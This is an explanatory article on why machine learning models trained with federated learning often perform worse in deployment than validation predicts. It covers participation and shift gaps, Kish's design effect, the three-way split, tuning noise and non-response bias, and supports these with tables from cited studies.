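# How learning agents with only local data misjudge their performance in deployment

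## Predicted and realised performance, and the three gaps between them

People who train a machine learning model usually test it before use on examples whose correct answers they know. They take the resulting score as a forecast, called the model's predicted performance. The score the model then achieves in use is its realised performance. The two normally differ somewhat, but the difference is harder to foresee when the training data are split among many holders, such as phones, hospitals or robots, and nobody can look at all the data together. An agent is a unit that learns from its own data in this way; much of the technical literature calls it a "client".

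A loss function scores how bad each prediction is. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Empirical risk is the average loss on the data at hand. Expected risk is the average loss over a whole probability distribution, like an average over an endless supply of cases of the same kind. Nobody can compute expected risk exactly, because nobody knows the distribution, but the average loss on a good number of new cases gives a fair estimate. The cases need to be new because training adjusts a model until its loss on the training data is low, so the empirical risk on those data is nearly always lower than the expected risk. A large enough neural network can bring its empirical risk on the training data close to zero and still make many mistakes on new cases.

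### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning is the best-known way to train one model on data that stay with their holders. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and an algorithm, federated averaging, that works in rounds. A server sends the current model parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a random selection of agents. Each selected agent adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss on its own data, then sends them back. The server averages the results, giving more weight to agents with more examples, and the next round starts from that average. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. Between 100,000 and 10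 million devices take part overall, out of a population of one million to 10 billion. Many of the phones that run a model may therefore have contributed nothing to its training.

Agents can also learn without a server. Each agent takes a training step on its own data and averages its parameters with those of a few linked neighbours, though the exact update rules vary. No single shared model exists at any point, although the agents' separate models can converge on a common one. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that phone platforms support direct links between devices rather poorly, while organisations can set them up more easily. Avent and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the model and the training settings, so a system without a server may still have a central authority.

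Privacy is the usual reason for leaving data where they are. The training data for a phone keyboard include everything a person types, even passwords, and removing names does not make the data safe, because an outsider can match the records against other datasets. Bandwidth is another reason. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB per second or less, and a user's photographs can take up far more space than a model. Between organisations, the obstacle is more often ownership. Hospitals and banks may want a joint model but be unable to exchange records because of confidentiality or the law, and some of them compete with each other.

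The requirement that data never leave the agent has loosened recently. *Advances and Open Problems* made local storage part of the definition of federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed a new definition based on privacy principles, under which agents should keep control over their data and over which programs may process them. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a Google system that follows this approach and is now in use for the Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, and secure server hardware decrypts them only for programs that Google has published in a public log. The people who run the training still cannot read the data. Daly and colleagues report that the system also covers more devices than its predecessor, and that the training schedule no longer depends on when phones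 are available. Owners can still opt out, however, so the training data still come from only some agents, which causes much of the difficulty in predicting performance.

### Three distributions and three kinds of shift

The standard description of such data has two levels. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) describes each record as the result of two draws. The first picks an agent from a meta-distribution, which is a distribution over agents, and the second picks a record from that agent's local distribution. For a handwriting recogniser, one writer's way of forming letters gives a local distribution, and the population of writers gives the meta-distribution. Agents whose data went into training are called participating, and the rest are called unseen, though the model may also run on them.

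Every number that follows depends on whether averages over agents count each agent equally or in proportion to its data. If heavy users of an app differ from occasional ones, the two averages differ too, so a report of an error rate should make clear which average it uses. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, add a level above agents by allowing for randomly drawn clusters of them, so that one might draw a region, then a hospital in it, then a patient.

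The deployment distribution is the distribution of cases the model meets in use. It differs from the meta-distribution for several ordinary reasons. Where phones do the training, they typically join only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi, which mostly means at night. Because night falls at different hours in different places, Avent and colleagues see a strong geographic bias in who contributes at any moment. Training may also need more memory than using the finished model does, which excludes cheaper phones from training even though they still use the model. Both the agents and their data also change over time.

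Distributions can differ in several ways, and it matters which one applies. In covariate shift, the inputs x (images, for example) change in frequency, but the relation of the label y, the correct answer, to the input stays the same. This happens to a handwriting recogniser when its new users slant their letters more than the old ones did, since a slanted "a" is still an "a". In label shift, the labels change in frequency, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same. An app that identifies animals from photographs will receive many more pictures of kangaroos in Australia than elsewhere, though kangaroos look much the same everywhere. In concept shift, the relation of label to input changes. For example, people in two regions type different next words after the same opening words.

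Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y given x), label shift changes p(y) but not p(x given y), and concept shift changes p(y given x). Under covariate shift, one model can in principle be right for everybody because there is a single relation to learn, but under concept shift its input must also include something that tells the two groups apart. Real data probably mix all three, and Avent and colleagues list how to describe such mixtures as an open problem.

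### The identity

Four risks of one and the same model are now on the table. Let T be its empirical risk on the training data, A its expected risk on the participating agents, M its expected risk over the meta-distribution, and D its expected risk on the deployment distribution. Then

D − T = (A − T) + (M − A) + (D − M),

or in words:

deployment risk − training risk = out-of-sample gap + participation gap + shift gap.

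The out-of-sample gap, A − T, is the change in performance from the training records to new records of the same agents. The participation gap, M − A, is the change from those agents to the population they came from. The shift gap, D − M, is the change from that population to the actual conditions of use. Yuan and colleagues defined the first two gaps, and Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, write the sum of those two as a single equation, averaged over the randomness in the data and in training.

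The identity is pure bookkeeping. A and M each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so it holds for any model and any data, with no assumption at all. Assumptions enter only when someone tries to estimate or limit one of the terms. Invented error rates show how it works:

| Where the model makes its predictions | Error rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of participating agents | 2% | |
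| New data from participating agents | 8% | 6 points (out-of-sample gap) |
| Unseen agents from the same meta-distribution | 11% | 3 points (participation gap) |
| Deployment distribution | 17% | 6 points (shift gap) |

The gaps of 6, 3 and 6 points add up to the 15 points between 2% and 17%. Suppose a team holds back some records from each participating agent and validates the model on those. It predicts an error rate of 8%, but the rate in deployment is 17%. In every 1,000 cases, it expected 80 mistakes and gets 170. The 8% figure is correct for new records from the agents that trained the model, but users needed the error rate in deployment. If the team had tested on agents outside the training set, it would have predicted 11%, which is still 6 points too low.

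Yuan and colleagues measured the first two gaps on six image and text tasks. With federated training, the participation gap ranged from 0.3 points of accuracy on two text tasks to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, so the 3 points in the example are at the high end. The out-of-sample gap varied far more. It was under 1 point on handwritten digits and more than 42 points on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 99.8% on the training data to 57.2% on new data from the same agents. When they trained the same kinds of model with all the data in one place, the participation gaps remained, and the one on CIFAR-100 was larger, at 4.3 points. This supports the view that the gap comes from which agents are in the sample, regardless of where the training happens. Among unseen agents, they also found a longer tail of agents with low accuracy, which the averages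 hide.

The gaps can also be negative. A model trained on difficult cases and used on easy ones has a negative shift gap, which may cancel a positive participation gap and make the team's forecast right by luck. In one common case, only the agents that trained the model use it and their data do not change, so D equals A. In the example, the shift gap would then be −3 points, cancelling the participation gap, and the forecast of 8% would hold. Whether the participation gap matters in practice therefore depends on who will use the model.

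The second gap, the participation gap, assumes that participating and unseen agents come from the same meta-distribution. If cheap phones cannot take part in training, the extra errors on them belong to the third gap, the shift gap, because these phones are unseen agents that had no chance of selection. The distinction matters in practice because recruiting more agents in the same way tends to shrink the participation gap, as the sample comes to resemble the meta-distribution, but does not bring in phones that the selection rule excludes.

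### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the difference between empirical and expected risk. It is useful because it can cover cases nobody has tested. In the example, the expected risk over the meta-distribution exceeds the training risk by 9 points. If the team had known a bound of 12 points that held with 95% probability, it could have stated before release that, with 95% probability, the error rate over the whole meta-distribution was at most 14%. Other bounds are weaker because they limit only the average difference over many hypothetical repetitions of sampling and training.

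An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a bound of 100 points or more on the gap rules nothing out. Such a bound is vacuous, though the theorem behind it may be correct and may still show what the gap depends on.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Suppose that each participating agent has a twin, drawn from the same meta-distribution, and that a coin toss decides which of the two takes part in training. The more accurately the toss can be inferred from the finished model, the more the model depends on the particular agents in its training set. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the participation gap by the average of √(2I), where I is the information the model contains about one toss, and bounds the out-of-sample gap by a similar term for individual records. A coin toss contains at most ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information, so each term can reach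 1.18, which is vacuous because neither gap can exceed 1. For the two terms to be equal and add up to the 9 points of the example, the model could contain only about 0.001 units per toss, some 0.15% of the maximum. Wang and colleagues also derive bounds that are easier to compute, and report that these were non-vacuous in experiments on two datasets.

Privacy guarantees also lead to bounds, because a model that reveals little about its data cannot have fitted them too closely. The strength of a guarantee is measured by a number ε. Changing one input to a training step can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy. For training in a single round, Filatrella and colleagues prove a bound to which each level of sampling contributes 2√(min(ε, ε(e^ε − 1))). At ε = 1, each of the two levels, agents and records, contributes 2, so the bound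 is four times the largest possible loss, which is 1. The bound falls below 1 only when ε is under about 0.23 at both levels.

A non-vacuous bound may still be of little use, since even a bound that allows an error rate of 60% counts as non-vacuous. These two theorems also cover only the first two gaps. Both assume that the participating agents are drawn independently from the meta-distribution, and both measure success on that same meta-distribution, so they don't cover the 6 points of shift in the example.

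### What an agent can measure from its own data

An agent can estimate its own share of the out-of-sample gap by holding back some of its records from training and counting the model's mistakes on them. This estimate may be rough, because with 50 records held back, one mistake changes the error rate by 2 percentage points. Averaging over many participating agents makes the estimate much steadier, and they need to share only their counts, not their records.

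A single agent cannot measure the participation gap. All its records, however many it collects, come from one draw from the meta-distribution, so they contain no information about how much other agents will differ. Measuring the gap requires both labelled data from agents that did not train and held-back records from agents that did, because, as Yuan and colleagues observe, splitting the data only between agents or only within them leaves one of the two risks unknown. A server can send a candidate model to agents it kept out of training and collect their scores. Agents that learn without a server would have to arrange something similar among themselves.

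For the shift gap, the relevant cases often do not exist yet when the team makes its forecast. Avent and colleagues describe how developers give the new model to some devices while others keep the old one, compare the results, and extend the release in stages so that they can withdraw a bad model early. This measures realised performance on a small part of the population, after deployment has begun. It also requires labels. A phone keyboard gets them automatically, since the user goes on to type the next word, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. An agent without labels can still check whether its inputs have changed in frequency, which would reveal many cases of covariate shift. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, in which case the agent cannot detect it without labels.

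## Why many records from few agents say little about the next agent

Suppose that 50 hospitals each test a model on 1,000 patients. The usual formula gives the overall error rate a very small margin of error because it treats the 50,000 patients as independent draws from one population. But patients at the same hospital share its scanners, its staff and the district it serves. If the model does badly on one of them, it will probably do a little worse than average on the others too, so the thousandth patient at a hospital adds much less information about a 51st hospital than the first did.

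### What a record is worth

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem, because interviewing several people on one street costs less than sending interviewers all over a country. Leslie Kish published the standard correction in 1965. Besides the sample sizes it needs one number, the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between agents:

ρ = variance between agents / (variance between agents + variance within agents).

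If agents do not differ at all, ρ is 0. If all the records of an agent give the same result, ρ is 1. With n records from each agent,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. The number of records divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would give an equally precise average.

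*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives the formula from a simple model. Every record has variance σ², two records from the same agent have correlation ρ, and records from different agents are uncorrelated. The sum of one agent's n records then has variance nσ² from the individual records plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between pairs. If the records were independent, the variance would be only nσ², and dividing the total by this gives the formula, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so even a small ρ matters when agents hold many records.

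For the 50 hospitals, take ρ = 0.05 and an error rate of 10%. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and 50,000 / 50.95 is about 981. The standard error of the error rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, rises from 0.13 to 0.96 percentage points. Other sample sizes give these values:

| Agents | Records per agent | Total records | Effective sample size | Standard error |
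|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 345 | 1.62 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 840 | 1.03 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 981 | 0.96 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 998 | 0.95 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 8,403 | 0.33 points |

However many records the 50 agents collect, the effective sample size never exceeds 50/0.05 = 1,000. A loss that is 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 5% of that variance is between agents, their true error rates have a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points. The average of 50 such rates then has a standard error of 6.7/√50, or 0.95 points, even if each agent's rate is measured exactly.

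A ρ of 0.05 is only an illustration. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a ρ of 0.01 increases standard errors by a factor of 1.04 with 10 records per group, 1.41 with 100 and about 3.3 with 1,000. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups when the members of each group are very alike. The relevant ρ is that of the model's losses, which can differ from that of the inputs. For example, hospitals may have very different patients and still get similar error rates from a robust model.

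Real agents hold unequal amounts of data, which lowers the effective sample size further. Gabler and colleagues derive that n should then be an average weighted by each agent's number of records. Suppose that 10 of the 50 hospitals supply 4,000 patients each and the other 40 supply 250 each. The total is still 50,000 and the plain average still 1,000, but the weighted average is 3,250, and the effective sample size falls from 981 to about 306. Weighting each hospital equally would raise it to about 942, but the result would then be the error rate for the average hospital rather than the average patient.

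A team can use the effective sample size instead of the actual one to compute a confidence interval. Anglin (2026) tested this in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, using simulated text classifiers whose accuracy averaged 90% across people, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people (a ρ of about 0.1). With about 30 texts from each of 20 people, nominal 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. A further correction for the small number of people, which replaces the normal distribution with the wider t distribution, raised this to 94.7%. This correction reduces the effective sample size by about 5% for 50 agents and by half for five.

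### Each level's contribution to the gap

So far the model has been fixed and only its test sample has varied. Training on few agents has a cost of its own, and Filatrella and colleagues analyse an example simple enough to calculate exactly, the Gaussian location model. Each of K agents has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with centre θ and variance σ₁². Each of its n records comes from a normal distribution around that mean, with variance σ₂². Training consists of averaging all the records, and the loss on a record is its distance from that average. Write

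V = σ₁² + σ₂² and Δ = σ₁²/K + σ₂²/(Kn).

V is the variance of a single record drawn from the whole population, and Δ is the variance of the trained average around θ. For a new record from a new agent, the difference between record and average has variance V + Δ, because the two vary independently. For a training record it has variance V − Δ, because that record helped to form the average and pulled it closer. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with variance v is √(2v/π), so

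expected risk − empirical risk = √(2/π) × (√(V + Δ) − √(V − Δ)) ≈ √(2/π) × Δ/√V.

Each level adds its variance divided by the number of draws at that level. If ρ = σ₁²/V, then Δ/V equals (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(Kn), which is one divided by Kish's effective sample size. So the formula for a survey's precision also gives the size of the gap in this model.

By the same calculation, the variance for a new record from a participating agent is V − σ₁²/K + σ₂²/(Kn). Moving from training records to new records from the same agents changes only the record term, which produces the out-of-sample gap, and moving from there to unseen agents changes only the agent term, which produces the participation gap. With 50 agents, 1,000 records each and ρ = 0.05, the agent term is 0.05/50 = 0.001 of V and the record term is 0.95/50,000 = 0.000019 of V, so the participation gap is about 53 times the out-of-sample gap.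 Further levels of grouping can make the records even less informative. If the 50 hospitals lie in five regions, and the 5% of variance splits into 2% between regions and 3% between hospitals within a region, the region term alone is 0.02/5 = 0.004 of V. The 50,000 records are then worth about 216 independent ones.

In absolute terms the gap is only about 0.1% of the loss, because an average has one adjustable number and cannot fit much. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so it can memorise both individual records and the habits of individual agents, and the ratio between the two gaps can then be quite different.

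### Noise and bias

Having data from only a few agents therefore causes two separate problems. The first is noise, because an error rate measured on 50 agents that took no part in training may be too high or too low. In the example, it is off by 0.96 points on average. The second is bias, because a model tends to do better on the agents it was fitted to than on new ones, a difference called the participation gap. Anglin makes the same distinction for texts by known speakers. Ignoring which texts share a speaker makes intervals too narrow, and a classifier that has learned a speaker's quirks will do worse on speakers it hasn't seen.

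A biased score can be very precise, which makes it easy to mistake for an accurate one. Suppose the 50 hospitals that trained the model each hold back 1,000 patients for testing. The average error rate on these patients estimates the expected risk across those 50 hospitals. Differences between the hospitals add no noise to this estimate, because all 50 are in the average. The standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply to a fifty-first hospital.

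The design effect measures only the noise. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) argues that the intraclass correlation is the better guide to bias, which arises when training and test records share signal specific to a group. The outcomes in the health surveys it examined had correlations of only 0.002 to 0.012, so there was little such signal for any model to learn. With 1,000 records per group, however, a correlation of 0.01 would still give a design effect of about 11, so noise can be a serious problem even where bias is negligible.

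### The three-way split

Yuan and colleagues measured the bias directly with what they call a three-way split. They first set aside some agents, typically 20%, as unseen. Within each remaining agent they then set aside some records, again typically 20%, and trained on the rest. The training records, the held-back records of participating agents and the records of unseen agents give one score each. The results below are for federated training, in per cent of predictions that were right:

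| Task | Training records | New records, participating agents | Unseen agents | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 (handwritten digits) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST-62 (digits and letters) | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
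| Stack Overflow (next word) | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

The scores are out of date, because Yuan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and current models do far better on such photographs. The gaps are of more lasting interest. On digits, the participation gap exceeds the out-of-sample gap of 0.4 points, as it does in the Gaussian model. In the other five tasks, the out-of-sample gap is larger.

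The noise just described also affects the gaps. CIFAR-100 had only 100 agents, of which 20 were unseen. The middle half of these 20 had accuracies between 51.9% and 56.7%, which suggests a standard error of roughly 0.8 points for their average. A gap of 3.0 points is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the true gap could well be 2 or 4 points.

The evidence that unseen agents have a longer tail of low accuracy is mixed. On digits, the agent at the 5th percentile (only 5% of agents do worse) was 100% accurate among participating agents and 91.7% accurate among unseen ones. However, a single mistake is enough to lower an agent with 12 test records to 91.7%. On CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare, the 5th percentiles of the two groups differ by half a percentage point or less.

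Two further experiments varied the number of participating agents. In the first, each agent contributed the same amount of data as before, so more agents also meant more data. Accuracy on unseen agents rose with every increase, and the participation gap tended to shrink. The second experiment, on digits, held the total amount of training data fixed and ranged from 5% of the agents contributing 128 records each to 80% contributing 8 each. Spreading the same number of records over more agents improved accuracy both on unseen agents and on new records from the participating ones. Kish's formula gives an idea of the difference, though it applies to estimating averages, not to training networks. At ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 7.35 with 128 records per agent and 1.35 with 8, so the same total gives an effective sample size over five times as large when it comes from more agents.

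The gap also grew as training continued on both text tasks, which Yuan and colleagues interpreted as overfitting to the participating agents. On CIFAR-100, a moderate penalty on large parameter values could reduce the gap, but a deeper network still had a sizeable one.

### Why artificial agents can hide the gap

In many federated learning experiments, researchers divide a public collection of images among simulated agents. A common method gives each agent a different mix of labels, so one may have many cats and few ships. The mix is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. For any given label, all agents draw their images from the same pool.

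Yuan and colleagues compared dividing the handwritten digits by label with the real division by writer. The artificial agents differed more in their labels than the real writers did, but the participation gap nearly vanished. Division by label also gave a minimal gap on the CIFAR photographs.

They therefore designed another method, semantic partitioning, which gives each agent similar images. For each label, a pretrained network turns the images into lists of numbers that describe their content, and a clustering algorithm sorts these lists into as many groups as there are agents. A matching procedure then joins groups across labels by pairing those with the closest distributions. For handwriting, the aim is to give each invented agent one style of "3" and a similar style of "7". The gap reappeared with these agents.

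To explain the difference, Yuan and colleagues write the participation gap as a sum over all possible records. Each record's loss is multiplied by the difference between its probability in the whole population and its average probability among the participating agents. If a few agents together already resemble the population, these differences are small and so is the gap. An agent whose data were assigned by label has images in every style for the labels it holds, so a handful of such agents covers nearly everything. A real writer has only one style, so it takes many writers for their average to resemble the population.

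Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. Yuan and colleagues estimated an average of 48 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) for the agents made by label, against 44 for real writers and about the same for agents made by semantic partitioning. The 4-nat difference loosely means that an agent made by label spreads over e⁴, or about 55 times, as much of the space of possible images. The estimates fit the explanation, but they come from one dataset, and Yuan and colleagues present the link to the gap as a hypothesis, which they checked with these estimates but did not prove.

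In the table of six tasks, the agents in both CIFAR datasets were made by semantic partitioning, so their gaps of 1.7 and 3.0 points depend partly on how sharply the clustering separated the images. The other four tasks use real writers, characters and website users as agents, and none of their gaps exceeded 0.9 points. A gap of 3 points is therefore a poor default guess for real agents, although newer measurements on other kinds of data include larger gaps.

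### Newer measurements

In *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, Bomatter and Gouk (2025) trained models on brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEG) and separately varied the number of people (the agents) and the number of short segments from each person (the records). They tested every model on people outside the training set. In two tasks, telling normal from abnormal recordings and diagnosing dementia, adding segments per person improved performance only a little, while adding people improved it a great deal, even when the total number of segments stayed the same.

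In the third task, recognising stages of sleep, by contrast, 25 people with the maximum number of segments each were enough to match the accuracy from 400 people with 5 segments each. One likely reason is that a sleeper passes through several stages in a night, so each person supplies examples of several labels, whereas a diagnosis is the same for all of a person's segments. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that anatomy and the many forms a disease can take may also matter. They recommend a pilot study before a team decides whether to recruit more people or record each for longer. Recruitment also has diminishing returns. Near the top of their range, they expected another 1,600 people to add about 1 point of accuracy. Few teams have data from nearly that many people. A 2019 review of 154 EEG studies, which they cite, found that half of the datasets covered fewer than 13 people.

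Language models that adapt to their users have the same kind of gap. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) split 323 users into two groups, trained one set of models on each group, and tested every model on both. Each user therefore counted once as seen and once as unseen, which removes the risk that the unseen users happen to be harder. Accuracy averaged 78.4% for seen users and 73.8% for unseen ones, a gap of 4.6 points.

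Another experiment in the paper suggests a possible cause. The models receive a user's history along with each query. The researchers trained some models with a similar user's history in place of the user's own, always pairing the same two people. Accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with the right histories. It fell to 76.1% when they then gave these models the users' own histories. A model can apparently use even a stranger's history to identify a user it was trained on, but it can't identify a new user this way. The researchers do not claim that memorisation explains the whole effect.

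*EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) also found that models of muscle signals performed substantially worse on new users, even after large-scale pretraining. This result held across nine configurations of pretrained models, with large differences from one user to the next. A few labelled examples from the new users often helped, but not for every task or user.

There is less evidence on federated fine-tuning, in which agents jointly adapt a pretrained model. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) compared several methods on image models, with agents that each held 10 classes. Most existing methods lost accuracy on unseen agents. A method that personalises the model for each participating agent lost the most, although the paper notes that it was not designed for new agents. The gap between participating and unseen agents appeared here even though the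 data were divided by label. This need not contradict Yuan and colleagues, who tested one shared model, because a model tailored to an agent's few classes can lose more accuracy when the classes change.

For language models, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) compares federated fine-tuning with pooled training and with training at a single institution, on two financial and two medical datasets. A Dirichlet-based procedure divides the training data among simulated institutions, and all the models for a dataset are tested on the same evaluation set. This comparison shows whether institutions do better by collaborating than by training alone. But the benchmark has no separate group of unseen institutions, so it cannot show how much worse the model would do at a bank or hospital that took no part.

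## Why validation on the agents' own data misleads

A team can test only on agents it kept out of training and still get a misleading score. One reason is that teams usually test many models and report the best score.

### Choosing the best of many models

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each training step. Practitioners usually train a model with each of many combinations, score every model on validation data (labelled records kept out of training) and keep the one with the lowest error rate.

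Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 20%, and the team scores each on a different set of 500 records. The standard error of each measured error rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.79 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the model that scores best will show an error rate of about 20 − 2.51 × 1.79 = 15.5%. Its lower rate is due to chance, and it will still be wrong on 20% of new records.

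The effect grows slowly with the number of models. The best of 10 would score about 17.2%, and the best of 1,000 about 14.2%. More records reduce the effect. With 5,000 per model, the best of 100 would score 18.6%. Having few agents increases it. If each set of 500 records came from just five agents, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size would be 84 and the best of 100 would score roughly 9%.

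In practice, some models are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true error rates had a standard deviation of 1.79 points, the same as the noise, the winner would have a validation error of about 13.7% and a true error of about 16.8%. Choosing by validation score would still have helped, but only half of the apparent lead would be real. A longer search can also lead to a worse choice, when a model with a lucky validation score replaces a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term overtuning for cases where the validation error improves while the true error gets worse.

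Teams often score all their models on the same validation set, which reduces the winner's advantage from luck. If the set happens to contain many easy records, all the models score better, so this luck doesn't put one ahead of another. If the scores of any two models have correlation r, the winner's advantage from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). Suppose that any two of the 100 models are both right or both wrong on 85% of records. Then r is 0.53, and the winner shows an error of about 16.9% instead of 15.5%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are very similar to each other, so researchers can reuse a test set for longer before its scores become misleading.

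The standard remedy is to score the selected model again on records that were not used to select it. In a federation, this means keeping a third group of agents for the final test, separate from those that train the models and those that help choose among them.

### Scores from a few agents

Federated tuning may lose the benefit of a shared validation set, because the server scores each model on whichever agents are available at the time. To measure the effect, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, trained 128 models on each of four datasets, using different combinations of five hyperparameters. They then simulated 100 searches. In each, they picked 16 models at random, scored them on a sample of validation agents and kept the best. The validation pools ranged from 100 agents for CIFAR-10 to 10,000 for posts by Reddit users. They then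 measured the chosen model's error rate across the entire pool, including the agents that had helped to choose it. The results therefore show how much sampling agents worsens the choice of model, but not how far the chosen model's score would be off for new agents.

Small samples raised the median error rate of the chosen model by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the other datasets. They also made results less reliable, raising the upper quartile on CIFAR-10 by 12%. About 100 agents were enough to come close to the result for the full pool, though the full pool for CIFAR-10 has only about 100 agents. The disadvantage of small samples grew as the search went on, as one would expect if a longer search gives more models the chance to score well by luck.

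To test how much the differences between agents mattered, Kuo and colleagues pooled the validation records and redistributed them at random, so that all agents had similar data. This made no difference when every agent took part. With smaller samples of agents, the searches found better models on average when the agents had similar data, but validating on a single agent still led to a poor choice of model.

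Privacy protection adds noise of its own. A published score can reveal something about the agents behind it, so the server adds a random number to each score before using it. In the simplest scheme that Kuo and colleagues describe, the average size of this number is

M/(ε × S),

where M is the number of scores, S is the number of agents behind each score, and ε is the strength of the privacy guarantee, which here protects an agent's whole contribution. A larger S helps because each agent then has less influence on the average. With 16 scores, 100 agents and ε = 1, the noise averages 16 points of accuracy, which would hide most differences between models. At ε = 0.1 it averages 160 points, more than the whole range of possible scores. A variant that reveals only which models came top can need less.

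In the experiments, sampling fewer than 1% of agents at ε = 1 gave results similar to choosing hyperparameters at random. At ε = 0.1, the search often failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 100 agents, and the other datasets needed at least 30% of their agents to avoid this.

Noise also changed which search method was best. Hyperband and BOHB, two popular methods, save computation by scoring models early in their training and dropping the weak ones. Without noise, one of these two did best on each dataset, but with 1% of the agents and ε = 100, that same method did worst. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the many rough, early scores that these methods rely on.

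The remedy they tested avoids using the agents' scores. The team runs the whole search on public data it holds, then uses the winning hyperparameters to train a single model on the agents' data. This worked very well when the public and private datasets posed the same kind of task, such as two sets of images or two sets of text. Badly matched data could give worse results than choosing hyperparameters at random. But when the agents' scores were noisy enough, even text from a programming website led to better settings for a handwriting recogniser than the handwriting agents' scores did. The method only chooses hyperparameters, so the team still needs scores from agents to predict how well the resulting model will perform.

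### Who answers, and whom the average hides

So far, the agents that supplied scores were mostly a random sample. In practice, phones answer when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and hospitals can answer only if their records are complete enough to score a model on. If some agents never answer, the error in the forecast is

share of silent agents × (their error rate − the error rate of those that answer).

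For example, if the half of the agents that answer have an error rate of 8% and the other half have 12%, the true average is 10% and the forecast is 2 points too low. Collecting more records from the agents that answer does not correct this.

*Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions* (2019) describes an experiment with the Firefox browser in which just under half of the enrolled users (360,518 of 723,581) sent updates and evaluation data. For *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020), Yang, Wang and colleagues recorded the state of 136,000 phones for a week and used the records to simulate federated training. By the time a model stopped improving, more than 30% of the phones had never contributed, and the most active 30% had done 81% of the computation. On real typing data, simulating phones with realistic availability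 and speed gave an accuracy 9.2% lower, in relative terms, than simulating phones that were always available and equally fast. Limited availability caused most of the loss, and differences in hardware caused little of it. The simulation matched phones' availability to users' data at random, so it leaves out any link between when people charge their phones and what they type, and the real bias could be larger.

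How a server schedules its work also affects which phones take part. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a system that needs M reports per round and expects a fraction d of the phones to drop out, so it waits until M/(1 − d) are available. For 100 reports and a 20% dropout rate, it waits for 125 phones. At quiet hours too few phones are available and no round starts, while at busy hours each phone has only a small chance of selection. Phones that are available only at the quietest or busiest times may therefore be under-represented. Google engineers acknowledged further sources of bias in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). Their system required a recent version of Android, at least 2 GB of memory and an unmetered connection, and most people in some countries rarely have such a connection.

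A Google keyboard experiment allows a direct comparison of predicted and realised performance. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, trained a model to hide search suggestions that users would probably ignore. They scored it on users' phones during training and again after its release:

| Setting | Measure | Predicted | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Suggestions still shown | 75.6% | 67.3% |
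| Moderate | Clicks kept | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Moderate | Rise in clicks per suggestion | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| Strict | Suggestions still shown | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Strict | Clicks kept | 40.5% | 32.4% |
| Strict | Rise in clicks per suggestion | 42.2% | 34.0% |

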